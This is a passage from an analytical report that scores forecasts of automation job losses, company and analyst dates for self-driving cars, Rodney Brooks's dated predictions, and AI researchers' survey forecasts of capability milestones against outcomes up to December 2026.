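No such check exists for the 16 percent, or about 22 million jobs eliminated. Employment changes for many reasons at once:

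change in total jobs = jobs technology creates − jobs technology removes + change from everything else

Official counts show only the net change in jobs, a gain of about 17.6 million, which is consistent with different effects of technology. If technology removed 22 million jobs and created 12.4 million, everything else must have added about 27 million. If technology removed 5 million and created 4 million, everything else added about 19 million.

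Forrester could also use this to defend its net figure, by saying that it meant only the effect of automation. For that figure to be right, other causes must have raised US employment by about 20 percent in ten years. That seems unlikely, since total employment grew by 6.6 percent between 2008 and 2018, although that decade included a deep recession.

Better records would help only partly. Official surveys can separate people who quit from people whose employers laid them off, but they do not record whether a machine was the reason. Many jobs also disappear without a dismissal, when someone retires and the employer doesn't hire a replacement. For example, *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, could show how the number of truck drivers in each age group changed over time,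 but not how many individuals had entered or left the work.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. Forrester writes that it hears every week from clients whose chief executives want to replace staff with AI, and that nine out of ten have no finished AI system to do the work. It concludes that most layoffs blamed on AI are really about money. Forrester sells advice to these companies and does not publish the conversations, so the nine-in-ten figure is only an impression. Employers can also have a motive to avoid mentioning automation.

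The pandemic makes forecasts due between 2020 and 2022 even harder to judge. The International Labour Organization estimated that 114 million fewer people worldwide had jobs in 2020 than in 2019, more than twenty times the net loss that the World Economic Forum had forecast for its 15 economies. Employment fell, as the Forum expected, but for a reason it had not considered. The Forum's 2020 report forecast net job growth by 2025, but it appeared in October 2020, when many workplaces were still shut. Reopening them would have produced net growth regardless of changes in technology.

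Occupation data from before the pandemic still allow a limited test of the Forum's 2016 forecast. Its figures imply that office and sales jobs combined would fall by about 2.7 percent over five years. Coelli and Borland found that such work grew by about 1 percent in the United States between 2013 and 2018. This is only weak evidence against the forecast because it covers one country and a slightly earlier period.

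### Truck-driver totals that are not yet due

The best-known forecast of driver job losses has often been repeated with the wrong date. In 2017 economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that US job losses from self-driving vehicles would peak at about 25,000 a month, or 300,000 a year. FreightWaves' *Beyond the headlines* quotes the original, which puts the peak "about 25 years from now", or around 2042, and covers bus and taxi drivers as well as truckers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Many Jobs Will Self-Driving Trucks Eliminate?* (2017) gave the same monthly figure but placed the change "over the next decade or so". The title of a table from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, describes the losses as "starting in about 25 years", although Goldman Sachs expected them to peak then.

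The retold version with the ten-year date has held up badly so far. The Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs* lists 1,678,280 heavy truck drivers in May 2015, and BLS counted 2,062,040 in May 2025, an increase of 23 percent. This increase is almost no evidence for or against the original, which expected few losses for decades. The same is true of a presentation by the economist Erica Groshen (2018), which estimated that self-driving vehicles would displace between 1.3 and 2.3 million US workers from 2018 to 2051, starting slowly and peaking in the mid-2040s. Even at the peak, they would add only about 0.13 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

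The International Transport Forum forecast demand for truck drivers in the United States and Europe at an earlier date, 2030. It projected how far trucks would travel, multiplied the distance by the number of drivers needed per million kilometres, and reduced the result by the share of traffic that might be driverless. It estimated that the two regions would need 6.4 million drivers in 2030 without driverless trucks, and that between 3.4 and 4.4 million of those jobs would become redundant if driverless trucks spread quickly. Based on these figures, FreightWaves reported that 70 percent of truck-driving jobs "could be eliminated by 2030". The calculation leaves out any extra freight that cheaper trucking would attract, so the losses would probably be smaller even if driverless trucks spread that quickly.

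The study called its four scenarios "not probabilistic forecasts", and one of them has no driverless trucks on public roads for 20 years. In the fastest scenario, driverless trucks start running on half of long-distance routes in 2021, which did not happen. The other fast scenario opens all long-distance routes to them in 2028 and is still formally possible. But the two fast scenarios leave only 0.9 to 1.3 million US driving jobs in 2030, and the country had 2.24 million heavy truck drivers in 2024.

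### Two long-range claims

In November 2015 Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, told a trade union conference that up to 15 million UK jobs "could be at risk of automation". Haldane (2015), in *Labour's share*, multiplied each occupation's probability of automation by the number of people in it and summed the results. This method avoids a cut-off for high risk but still gives no date. Chu (2015), in *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England*, dated the risk only roughly, to "in the coming decades".

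If the 15 million jobs were to go at a steady rate, about 8 million would have gone by now on a 20-year timeline, or about 4 million on a 40-year one. But the number of people working in the UK rose from about 31 million in 2015 to about 34 million in 2025. That rules out a large net loss, though machines could still have taken over several million jobs while other employers created more. Haldane himself told his audience that such projections "may be far too pessimistic", according to ForexLive's *BOE chief-economist and perma-bear Andy Haldane has delivered a speech*.

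In December 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that by 2030 machines could take over between "almost zero" and a third of work activities, according to Campus Technology's *The Future of Work When Machines Take It Over* (2018). If the share rose steadily to a third, it would reach about 23 percent by the end of 2026. New technology usually spreads slowly at first, so the share could be well below 23 percent today and still reach a third by 2030. Work activities are also not the same as jobs. Because the range is so wide, only a share above a third by 2030 could prove McKinsey wrong, and no official statistic measures that share.

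## Companies' and analysts' dates for self-driving cars

Forecasts of lost driving jobs depend on when vehicles can work without drivers. In the 2010s, most of the predicted dates came from companies that hoped to sell driverless cars or rides in them. Between 2012 and 2020, nine companies made the fourteen promises scored here.

### What the companies promised

In September 2012, Google hosted the signing of a California law that allowed tests of self-driving cars. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience they could "count on one hand the number of years" until people could experience the technology, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012). That day he also predicted that self-driving cars would be commercially available within a decade.

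Other companies gave dates for cars that people could buy. Nissan (2013) promised "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020" but did not specify how much of the driving the cars would do. Vision Systems Design's *NASA partners with Nissan on self-driving cars* described the goal as cars that could handle nearly all situations, including city driving. In 2015, Wang Jin of the Chinese technology company Baidu said the company would be selling driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020, according to Gizmodo Australia.

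Ford followed in August 2016 with a promise of fully autonomous cars in 2021. Its press release, reprinted in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), used "high-volume" three times to describe the planned car. A month later John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years (Krisher, *Exec*, 2016). In *The Third Transportation Revolution*, Zimmer added that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. Lyft set up its own self-driving unit, Level 5, in 2017. Slides introducing the unit, by Lyft employee Castor, still gave the date as "within five years", so the deadline had slipped by about a year.

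General Motors (GM) told investors in November 2017 that it would start a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019. Uber planned to buy up to 24,000 Volvos for its self-driving fleet, according to Crowe, with deliveries due by 2021. Waymo planned to open a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2018. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that it would build up to 20,000 electric cars for Waymo in the first two years of production, which could make one million trips a day. Deliveries were due between 2020 and 2022.

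Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made promises about self-driving cars almost every year. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy" in about two years. In each year from 2018 to 2023 he expected full self-driving that year or the next. His most famous promise came in April 2019, when he told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road the following year. He acknowledged that it might take "a year and three months" and that regulators would not approve them everywhere.

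Many of those taxis would have been cars that customers already owned. Tesla planned to take 20 to 30 percent of what the owners earned, according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019). Tesla therefore didn't need to build a million new vehicles in a year, but it did need software that could drive without supervision. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* reports that Musk expected the cars to meet Tesla's standards by the second quarter of 2020.

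### How the promises turned out

Several of these promises came partly true, so the result depends on the scoring rules. The table uses these:

- A small service counts, even in one city, if the company promised no particular size. It must carry members of the public with no driver on board.
- If the company gave a number, it had to reach that number. "Up to 20,000" counts as 20,000.
- A car that needs a human ready to take over counts only if the company promised that kind of car. Honda did, with a Level 3 car due by 2020.
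- A taxi service does not fulfil a promise to sell cars to consumers.
- A promise counts as abandoned if the company closed, sold or gave away the unit that was working on it before fulfilling it.

Delays are in calendar years, except for Honda's. For promises that are still unmet, the delay runs to 2026 and is a minimum.

| Promise | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012: people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Late: approved riders in Chandler, Arizona, from 2019 | 2 years |
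| Google, 2012: self-driving cars commercially available | 2022 | On time: Waymo sold driverless taxi rides near Phoenix | None |
| Nissan, 2013: several self-driving models | 2020 | Not met | 6+ years |
| Baidu, 2015: driverless cars on sale in China | 2020 | Not met; Baidu runs driverless taxis instead | 6+ years |
| Tesla, 2015: complete autonomy | 2017 | Not met; owners must still supervise their cars | 9+ years |
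| Ford, 2016: high-volume driverless car for ride-hailing | 2021 | Abandoned: Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 | 5+ years |
| Lyft, 2016: most rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Abandoned: Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 | 5+ years |
| GM, 2017: driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Late: San Francisco in 2022; closed in 2024 | 3 years |
| Uber, 2017: up to 24,000 self-driving Volvos | 2021 | Abandoned: Uber gave away its unit in 2020 | 5+ years |
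| Honda, 2017: a Level 3 car | 2020 | Late: March 2021 | 3 months |
| Waymo, 2018: driverless taxis in Phoenix | 2018 | Late: opened with safety drivers, went driverless in 2019 | 1 year |
| Waymo and Jaguar, 2018: up to 20,000 cars | 2022 | Not met: Waymo had about 4,000 cars of all makes | 4+ years |
| Tesla, 2019: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | Not met: about 1,300 | 6+ years |
| Tesla, 2020: basic functions of a Level 5 car | 2020 | Not met | 6+ years |

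Of their 14 promises, the companies met one on time and four between three months and three years late. They abandoned three, and the other six are overdue. The median delay for the 13 promises not met on time is at least five years, and it will grow if those still unmet remain so.

Judging the promises by a different rule would change the overall result little. If small services did not count, none of the fourteen promises would have been met on time. If a taxi service counted as a car on sale, Baidu's promise would be late instead of unmet, but still only one promise would have been met on time. GM is a borderline case because it had talked of a large-scale launch without giving a number. According to Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), GM's subsidiary Cruise was the first company with a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city. GM suspended the service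 in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a person whom another car had hit, and later disbanded Cruise.

Companies did worst on promises of a large number of vehicles or share of rides. Lyft, Uber, Tesla, and Waymo with Jaguar all made such promises, and none has reached its target. Of the ten other promises, companies kept five, four of them late. Waymo may still reach its number. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, which would be five years after the date in the Jaguar deal. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also gives a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

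Tesla is much further from the million robotaxis that Musk promised for 2020. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 in December 2026, about 0.13% of that number. Tesla's whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without human supervisors by August 2026, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

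These fourteen promises were chosen partly because they are famous, so a larger set is a useful check. Rodney Brooks has tracked a 2017 collection of 23 predictions by industry leaders, including one that Audi would have a fully autonomous car by 2017. Seventeen were due by the end of 2021, and Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, found that none had come true or was close. Twelve of the promises in the table were also due by then, and companies met none of them on time. The two sets probably overlap, and Brooks is stricter about what counts as driverless.

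None of the companies gave a probability, though Musk said he felt "very confident" about the million robotaxis. A forecaster who gave each of the fourteen promises a 90 percent chance of being met on time would have had a Brier score of 0.75, while one who gave each a 10 percent chance would have scored 0.07 (lower is better).

### Analysts' totals

Analysts also forecast how many self-driving vehicles there would be or how much of the traffic they would carry. Only one of the three best-known forecasts of this kind has reached its target date.

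| Forecast | Due | Position by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider, 2016: 10 million self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | Very few driverless cars in 2020 | Wrong for driverless cars; unclear if partly automated cars count |
| IHS Automotive, 2016: 21 million sold a year worldwide | 2035 | Its interim figure for 2025 was nearly 600,000 | Not due; interim figure missed |
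| RethinkX, 2017: driverless electric fleets carry 95% of US passenger miles | 2030 | Far below 1% | Not due; almost certainly wrong |

Business Insider said that not all of its 10 million cars would be fully autonomous. Cars that could steer and control their speed while the driver watched were already common by 2020, so the number might be right under a loose enough definition of a self-driving car. Gizmodo Australia also reported Business Insider's accompanying forecast that cars able to handle every situation on a trip without the driver's help would appear in 2019. That forecast would still be wrong under the looser definition.

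The forecast was also exaggerated in retelling, much as the 47 percent figure was. Streetsblog USA's *Was 2020 The Year Driverless Cars Became Inevitable?* (2020) reported that "leading experts" had estimated there would be 10 million fully self-driving cars by the end of 2020, and that the actual number was zero. The original forecast included partly automated cars, and the actual number was slightly above zero because Waymo was running some cars without drivers in Arizona.

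In 2014 the research firm IHS Automotive projected worldwide sales of about 230,000 self-driving cars in 2025 and 11.8 million in 2035. In 2016 it raised those figures to nearly 600,000 and 21 million. Both projections for 2025 were too high, and the later one was further off. The world had only thousands of driverless taxis that year, and few carmakers sold even a Level 3 car. Sales could still grow quickly before 2035, but from a much smaller base than IHS expected.

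RethinkX, a US think tank, forecast that driverless electric vehicles owned by fleets would carry 95 percent of US passenger miles by 2030. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven a little over 200 million miles in total without a driver's help, according to Kothari. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles every year. Even if Waymo had driven all of its 200 million miles in the past year, driverless mileage would have to grow about 14,000-fold by the end of 2030, doubling about every four months. Waymo plans to grow from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 in 14 months, which means doubling about every six months, and a company can hardly keep up that pace for years.

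RethinkX predicted the change would come within ten years of regulators approving driverless vehicles. US states have approved them at different times and under different conditions, so a defender of the forecast could count the ten years from a later date and move the deadline past 2030.

### Cautious dates and companies that gave none

Honda came closest to its date partly because it promised only a Level 3 car, which does not have to handle every situation. Honda also built only about 100 of the cars, which it leased to customers in Japan.

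McKinsey was similarly cautious in a 2017 report that Gizmodo Australia quotes. It expected Level 4 vehicles to appear within about five years, first in particular places and for particular uses, and warned that checking their reliability could take years. This matches what happened well, but McKinsey gave no number of vehicles, which made its forecast easier to get right than Business Insider's.

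Apple worked on a car for about a decade and cancelled the project in 2024. It never announced a launch date, so it stayed out of lists of failed predictions. Public dates alone are therefore weak evidence of how well companies judged the technology in private.

Some companies had also been more cautious before the boom. In 2010 GM and its Chinese partner SAIC promised autonomous vehicles by 2030, one of several GM promises that Brooks takes from Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*. The earliest, made at the 1939 World's Fair, was for 1960. By 2017 GM was promising driverless taxis for 2019. Musk also became less cautious. In October 2014 he expected that people would be able to sleep in a self-driving car by 2023, but in December 2015 he said complete autonomy was only two years away. The cautious forecasts from 2010 and 2014 were better than the ones that replaced them.

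### Why the dates were too early

**Extrapolating from early progress** fits Brin's first promise well. At the 2012 signing, Brin said that Google's cars had driven several hundred thousand miles with some human help, and about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention, but that this wasn't good enough. US drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. If 50,000 miles was the typical distance between interventions, and each intervention prevented a crash, the cars had to become ten times as reliable to match human drivers. If their reliability had doubled every 18 months, an invented but plausible rate, that would have taken five years.

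The same rate gives a different date if the standard is deaths. Brin put US road deaths at 40,000 a year, or about one per 75 million miles. Going from 50,000 miles to 75 million would take a 1,500-fold improvement, or about 16 years. Few interventions prevent a death, so this overstates how much the cars had to improve. Even so, someone could extrapolate honestly from good data and still be wrong by a decade, depending on how safe the cars had to be.

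Extrapolation explains Tesla's later promises less well. A forecaster who learns from missed dates should start allowing more time, but Musk allowed three years in October 2015 and less than one year in most of his promises from 2019 to 2023. He also understood the difficulty, pointing out in May 2017 that nobody would want to sleep in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. Still, he may have believed each new date because each new version of the software was much better than the last.

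**Raising money and recruiting.** Musk announced the million robotaxis at an investor event, where Tesla estimated a gross profit of $30,000 per car per year. Asked about some of the larger figures on a slide, he replied, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there," The Truth About Cars reported. That suggests he took little care over the numbers, but it is weaker evidence that he meant to mislead investors. If he wanted to raise the share price, he seems to have failed, because the same article reported that the stock fell.

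Tesla also faced few legal consequences for missing such dates. Investors sued over Musk's statements about self-driving, but in 2024 a US judge dismissed the case, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "puffery", meaning vague corporate optimism. The pay package that shareholders approved in November 2025 gives Musk a direct financial reason to deliver, since one of its targets is a million robotaxis in operation, but it came too late to explain the 2019 promise.

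Other companies probably announced dates partly to recruit staff and find partners. Ford announced its 2021 date together with plans to double its staff in Silicon Valley. Lyft used Zimmer's forecast in slides inviting companies developing self-driving cars to test their technology on its network. But a company that sincerely expected driverless cars by 2021 would also have hired engineers and looked for partners, so these facts show that optimistic dates were useful, but not whether executives believed them.

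**Competing announcements.** Companies that had made very different amounts of progress chose nearly the same dates. Between 2013 and 2017, Nissan, Baidu, Ford, Lyft, Uber and Honda made promises due in 2020 or 2021. BMW and Volvo also named 2021, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*. When Ford announced its date, Google had been working on self-driving cars for seven years, while Ford was still expanding its test fleet to about 30 cars. The dates would probably have varied more if each company had based its date on its own test results.

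Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, denied that competition was the reason, saying "We're not in a race to be first" (Sage and Lienert, 2016, *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021*). His denial is weak evidence either way. The companies could also have reached similar dates without competitive pressure, because they followed the same research and 2020 is a convenient round number for a plan.

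**Executives outside their field.** Zimmer ran a ride-hailing company that was relying on GM for its self-driving cars, so he had little technical basis for a date. Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, supported his date by pointing out that he had promised a mass-market electric car by 2010 and delivered the Leaf that year. That was weak evidence for a self-driving forecast, because an electric car still has a driver to deal with whatever happens on the road.

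But technical knowledge did not prevent the problem. Ford's chief technical officer, Raj Nair, publicly supported the 2021 plan, and Brin was closely involved in Google's project. Brin's two dates held up better than Zimmer's or Ghosn's, but he had promised less, because he did not say how many people would use the cars or where.

Musk often said that regulators might delay Tesla's cars even after the technology was ready. They may have done so in some places, but they do not explain most of the delay. Texas has comparatively few restrictions on driverless vehicles, yet Tesla did not carry passengers there without a supervisor in the car until January 2026, five years after the million robotaxis were due.

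## Expert surveys, dated personal predictions and bets

The companies that named dates for self-driving cars had cars or rides to sell. Researchers and forecasters with less at stake also published dates, often with a clearer test of whether the prediction had come true. Their predictions were more accurate overall than the companies', but some were still wrong by a wide margin, with dates that were too early or far too late.

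### Rodney Brooks's dates

Rodney Brooks wrote his list of predictions of January 1, 2018 partly because the press and the public feared that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. The list has 18 entries on cars, including a few on electric and flying cars. Only one of the 18 has a "by" date as well as a "no earlier than" date. In it, Brooks predicted that a major city would ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031.

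A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event happens before the stated date. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2050" beside every entry would have a nearly perfect score today, so Brooks's record is better evidence of what would not happen quickly than of when things would happen. But in 2018 people disagreed mainly about whether driverless cars would come quickly, and his dates contradicted executives who were promising the cars for 2020 or 2021.

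In his yearly reviews, Brooks keeps the original wording and dates, adds comments, and marks each date that has come due as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, described the reviews as a way to certify that he meant the predictions seriously. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) introduced his sixth review by suggesting that sceptics could feel "ultimately validated", because the authorities had ordered driverless taxis off the streets. That conclusion was premature, since Waymo had about 1,800 cars in five cities by August 2025, according to a count that Brooks cites.

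In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well", but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". This verdict also covers his predictions about robots, AI and space travel, and some of the clearest cases of optimism were not about driverless cars. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would reach 30 percent of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5 percent. For driverless taxis, the dispute is over whether he was too pessimistic.

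### Do remotely assisted cars count?

In 2018 Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service letting riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major US city no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years ahead of his date. He did not mark the prediction as wrong, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for technology that appears to do what companies promised but has people working out of sight.

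Critics call this rewriting the test. A reader accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" in a comment on the discussion site Hacker News, under *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, calvinfo's link to Brooks's review. The reader cited California figures for 2024 of about 10,000 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,000 for Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company. Brooks wrote, without giving a source, that remote staff are believed to step in every few miles. Both claims can be true, because a disengagement happens when the system stops driving or a person takes over, not when a car asks a remote worker a question and then keeps driving itself.

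Brooks's best evidence is a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's cars sometimes ask a person to confirm what to do at a dark traffic light, and that day requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stopped cars blocked intersections. Waymo said its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The incident shows that the service depended on remote staff in an emergency, but not that those staff were driving the cars.

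The wording of the 2018 entry favours the critics. It doesn't mention remote help, and the comment beside it compares the service with what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already offered. In Brooks's defence, he had raised the objection about remote safety drivers in January 2020, before Waymo reached San Francisco. He also applies the same strict test to the industry, and counted none of the 18 predictions by executives that had come due by January 2026 as fulfilled.

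Brooks has not been fully consistent, though. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in summer 2026, he relaxed the test for another entry, on taxi services in 50 cities, by counting remotely assisted cars. He expected to be right about that entry under either test. If he had relaxed the test for the 2032 entry too, he would have been wrong about it.

| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | If remotely assisted cars don't count | If they do count |
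|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right, still not achieved | Right, San Francisco in 2022 |
| Similar services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Right | Right, Waymo was in five cities in 2025 |
| Similar services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Very likely right | Very likely right |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | 2032 | Not due | Wrong by eight years |
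| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not due | Not due |
| A major city bans human-driven cars from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | Very likely right on 2027, doubtful on 2031 | The same |

(Brooks's 2020 review gave the first date as 2022, but the score is the same with either date.)

The dispute changes the score of only one prediction, but that prediction describes the service Waymo now sells. If his words are given their ordinary meaning, Brooks was much too pessimistic about when such a service would first appear but right about how slowly it would spread. To prove the 50-city prediction wrong, Waymo would have to expand from about ten cities to fifty during 2027, and Brooks had not heard of any plan to do so.

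His newer judgements include fixed dates less often and are harder to score. In January 2026 he wrote that only Waymo and Zoox would decide whether self-driving cars succeeded in the United States, and that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Tesla gave its first rides without a supervisor in the car that month, so his judgement about Tesla already looks doubtful.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

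The best-known survey of AI researchers took place in May and June 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked when AI would manage 32 tasks and when machines could do several whole jobs. They received answers from 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which appeared in a journal in 2018.

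A task counted as feasible once one of the best-equipped laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. A job counted as automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what machines can do, so forecasts based on them don't predict when machines will be widely used or when jobs will be lost.

Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought an event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within each of three fixed numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve of probability over time to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The forecasts below are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent.

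| Milestone | 2016 forecast | Position in December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | 2022 | Apparently not met | At least 4 years too early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Met by 2023 | About 3 years too late |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Not met for the whole job | Not due |
| Compose and record a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | Arguably met | Slightly too late, if met |
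| Do a retail salesperson's job | 2031 | Not met | Not due |
| Routinely prove new theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 | Met | About 33 years too late |

The survey's largest error by far was in mathematics. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The survey also required the system to come up with the theorems itself, whereas people had posed these problems. Even if that condition delays the milestone by a few years, the forecast was still off by decades. The same researchers had expected AI to take until 2050 just to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a contest whose problems have known solutions.

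The song is the hardest to judge because "good enough" has no fixed test. AI systems now produce complete songs on request, and in November 2025 an AI-generated song topped a Billboard country downloads chart. But a song can lead that chart with a few thousand sales, so this is much weaker evidence than reaching the main Top 40 would be.

Physical tasks came later than forecast. Robots still could not do laundry in early 2023. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that the grasping in humanoid robot companies' videos was painfully slow and usually just a pinch, which suggests that robots were still some way from matching a shop worker's speed. The forecast date for truck driving is a year away, but driverless trucks are still rare, and driving is only part of the job. A defender of the forecast could argue that it required only that machines capable of the whole job could be built, even if nobody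 had built them. No public record can show that such machines could not have been built, which is a weakness of defining the event as "feasible".

Levermore (2023) scored the 32 tasks in February 2023 and found that AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding but slower in robotics and in playing games, so the delays were not limited to physical work. The respondents expected AI to beat the best players of Angry Birds, a simple game of aiming and physics, by 2019. It had still not done so when Alexander reviewed the survey in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. Researchers may have put less effort into Angry Birds than into language, so the delay may be weak evidence of how hard the game is.

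Levermore judged that 10 tasks had been achieved, while the median answers implied about 9. The total was close because the errors in different fields cancelled out. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to be achieved 1.5 times as fast (0.29).

A forecaster who gave every task the same probability, the base rate of 10 in 32, would have done as well as the researchers, with a score of 0.21. However, that base rate is known only in hindsight, and Levermore rounded the probabilities in a way that counted against the researchers. They did know something about the order in which the tasks would be achieved, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks.

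### Why the 2022 survey did worse

Six years later, Grace's team asked a new group of researchers about the same tasks, with nearly the same wording. By Alexander's count, nine of the milestones came earlier than this group had expected, and none came on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside the range of dates to which the researchers had given a 90 percent chance.

Some of the nine had already happened. The program Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 group's median date for AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027. One explanation is that respondents assumed no survey would ask about something already achieved, so they looked for a harder meaning in the question. Alexander tested this with five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. Nobody had achieved these at the time of the survey, so respondents had no such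 reason to look for a harder meaning, but their median forecasts were still between four and ten years away.

Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing how hard a task sounded more than predicting a date. Someone who thinks a task is hard but possible may say "about six years" whenever asked. If respondents had kept to fixed dates, their forecasts would not have moved between 2016 and 2022. If they had given the same number of years each time, the forecasts would have moved by six years. The median shift was three years. This habit may also make the 2016 group look better than it was, since its usual "five to ten years" happened to end around the release of ChatGPT.

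The effect of wording supports this explanation. For the hit song, respondents asked to name the year with a 50 percent chance typically said ten years away, while those asked for the probability within ten years typically said 27.5 percent. The largest gap was between two questions about human-level AI that describe almost the same event. The 2016 respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but gave the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 122 years.

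In the 2016 survey, answers on human-level AI varied with the region where respondents had studied, but seniority and citation counts did not predict them. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The group that had studied in Asia also expected machines to be able to do a retail salesperson's job by about 2026, ten years earlier than the date the other group gave. Differences in knowledge of machine learning are unlikely to explain these gaps.

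Researchers revised their forecasts in the right direction, but by much too little. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reports a 2019 survey that went back to some of the 2016 respondents and found earlier forecast dates for several near-term milestones. The 2022 respondents also moved the date for publishable mathematics 29 years earlier, to 2037 in the version of the question that Alexander uses.

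### The 2023 survey, after ChatGPT

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), conducted in October 2023, was much larger than the 2022 round. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15 percent. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The date by which they gave a 50 percent chance of every occupation being automatable moved from 2164 to 2116.

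They changed their minds much less about specific tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that those dates moved earlier by an average of one year. Researchers thought AI was 22 years from producing publishable mathematics and 27 years from solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar award. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these, was proved three years after the survey. The survey asked for a solution with no further human input, which is stricter than a proof made with AI, but that difference is unlikely to account for a gap of 24 years.

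When respondents were asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in computing or mathematics, with 91 answers compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners. They were computer scientists, so they may have thought first of the work they knew, and they were probably picturing whole jobs rather than single tasks. Still, computing and mathematics are among the fields in which AI has since advanced fastest.

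Forecasts for more physical jobs moved the other way. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that researchers in the later rounds gave later dates than in 2016 for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons, and an earlier date for AI researchers. These changes fit what has happened since. However, forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks compared also moved later, even though AI had improved greatly in the meantime.

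Experts have continued to underestimate progress in software. A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best AI system to score 14 percent in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later sets could be harder, but the median forecast still seems to have been years too late.

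### Vehicle experts, Metaculus and a bet

People in the vehicle industry erred in the opposite direction, expecting self-driving vehicles too early. McKinsey has repeatedly surveyed them about when they expect different kinds of self-driving vehicle. The dates they gave in 2023 were two to three years later than those given in 2021, so the expected wait had not shortened. AI researchers also kept predicting that events were roughly the same number of years away, which made many of their forecasts about language too late.

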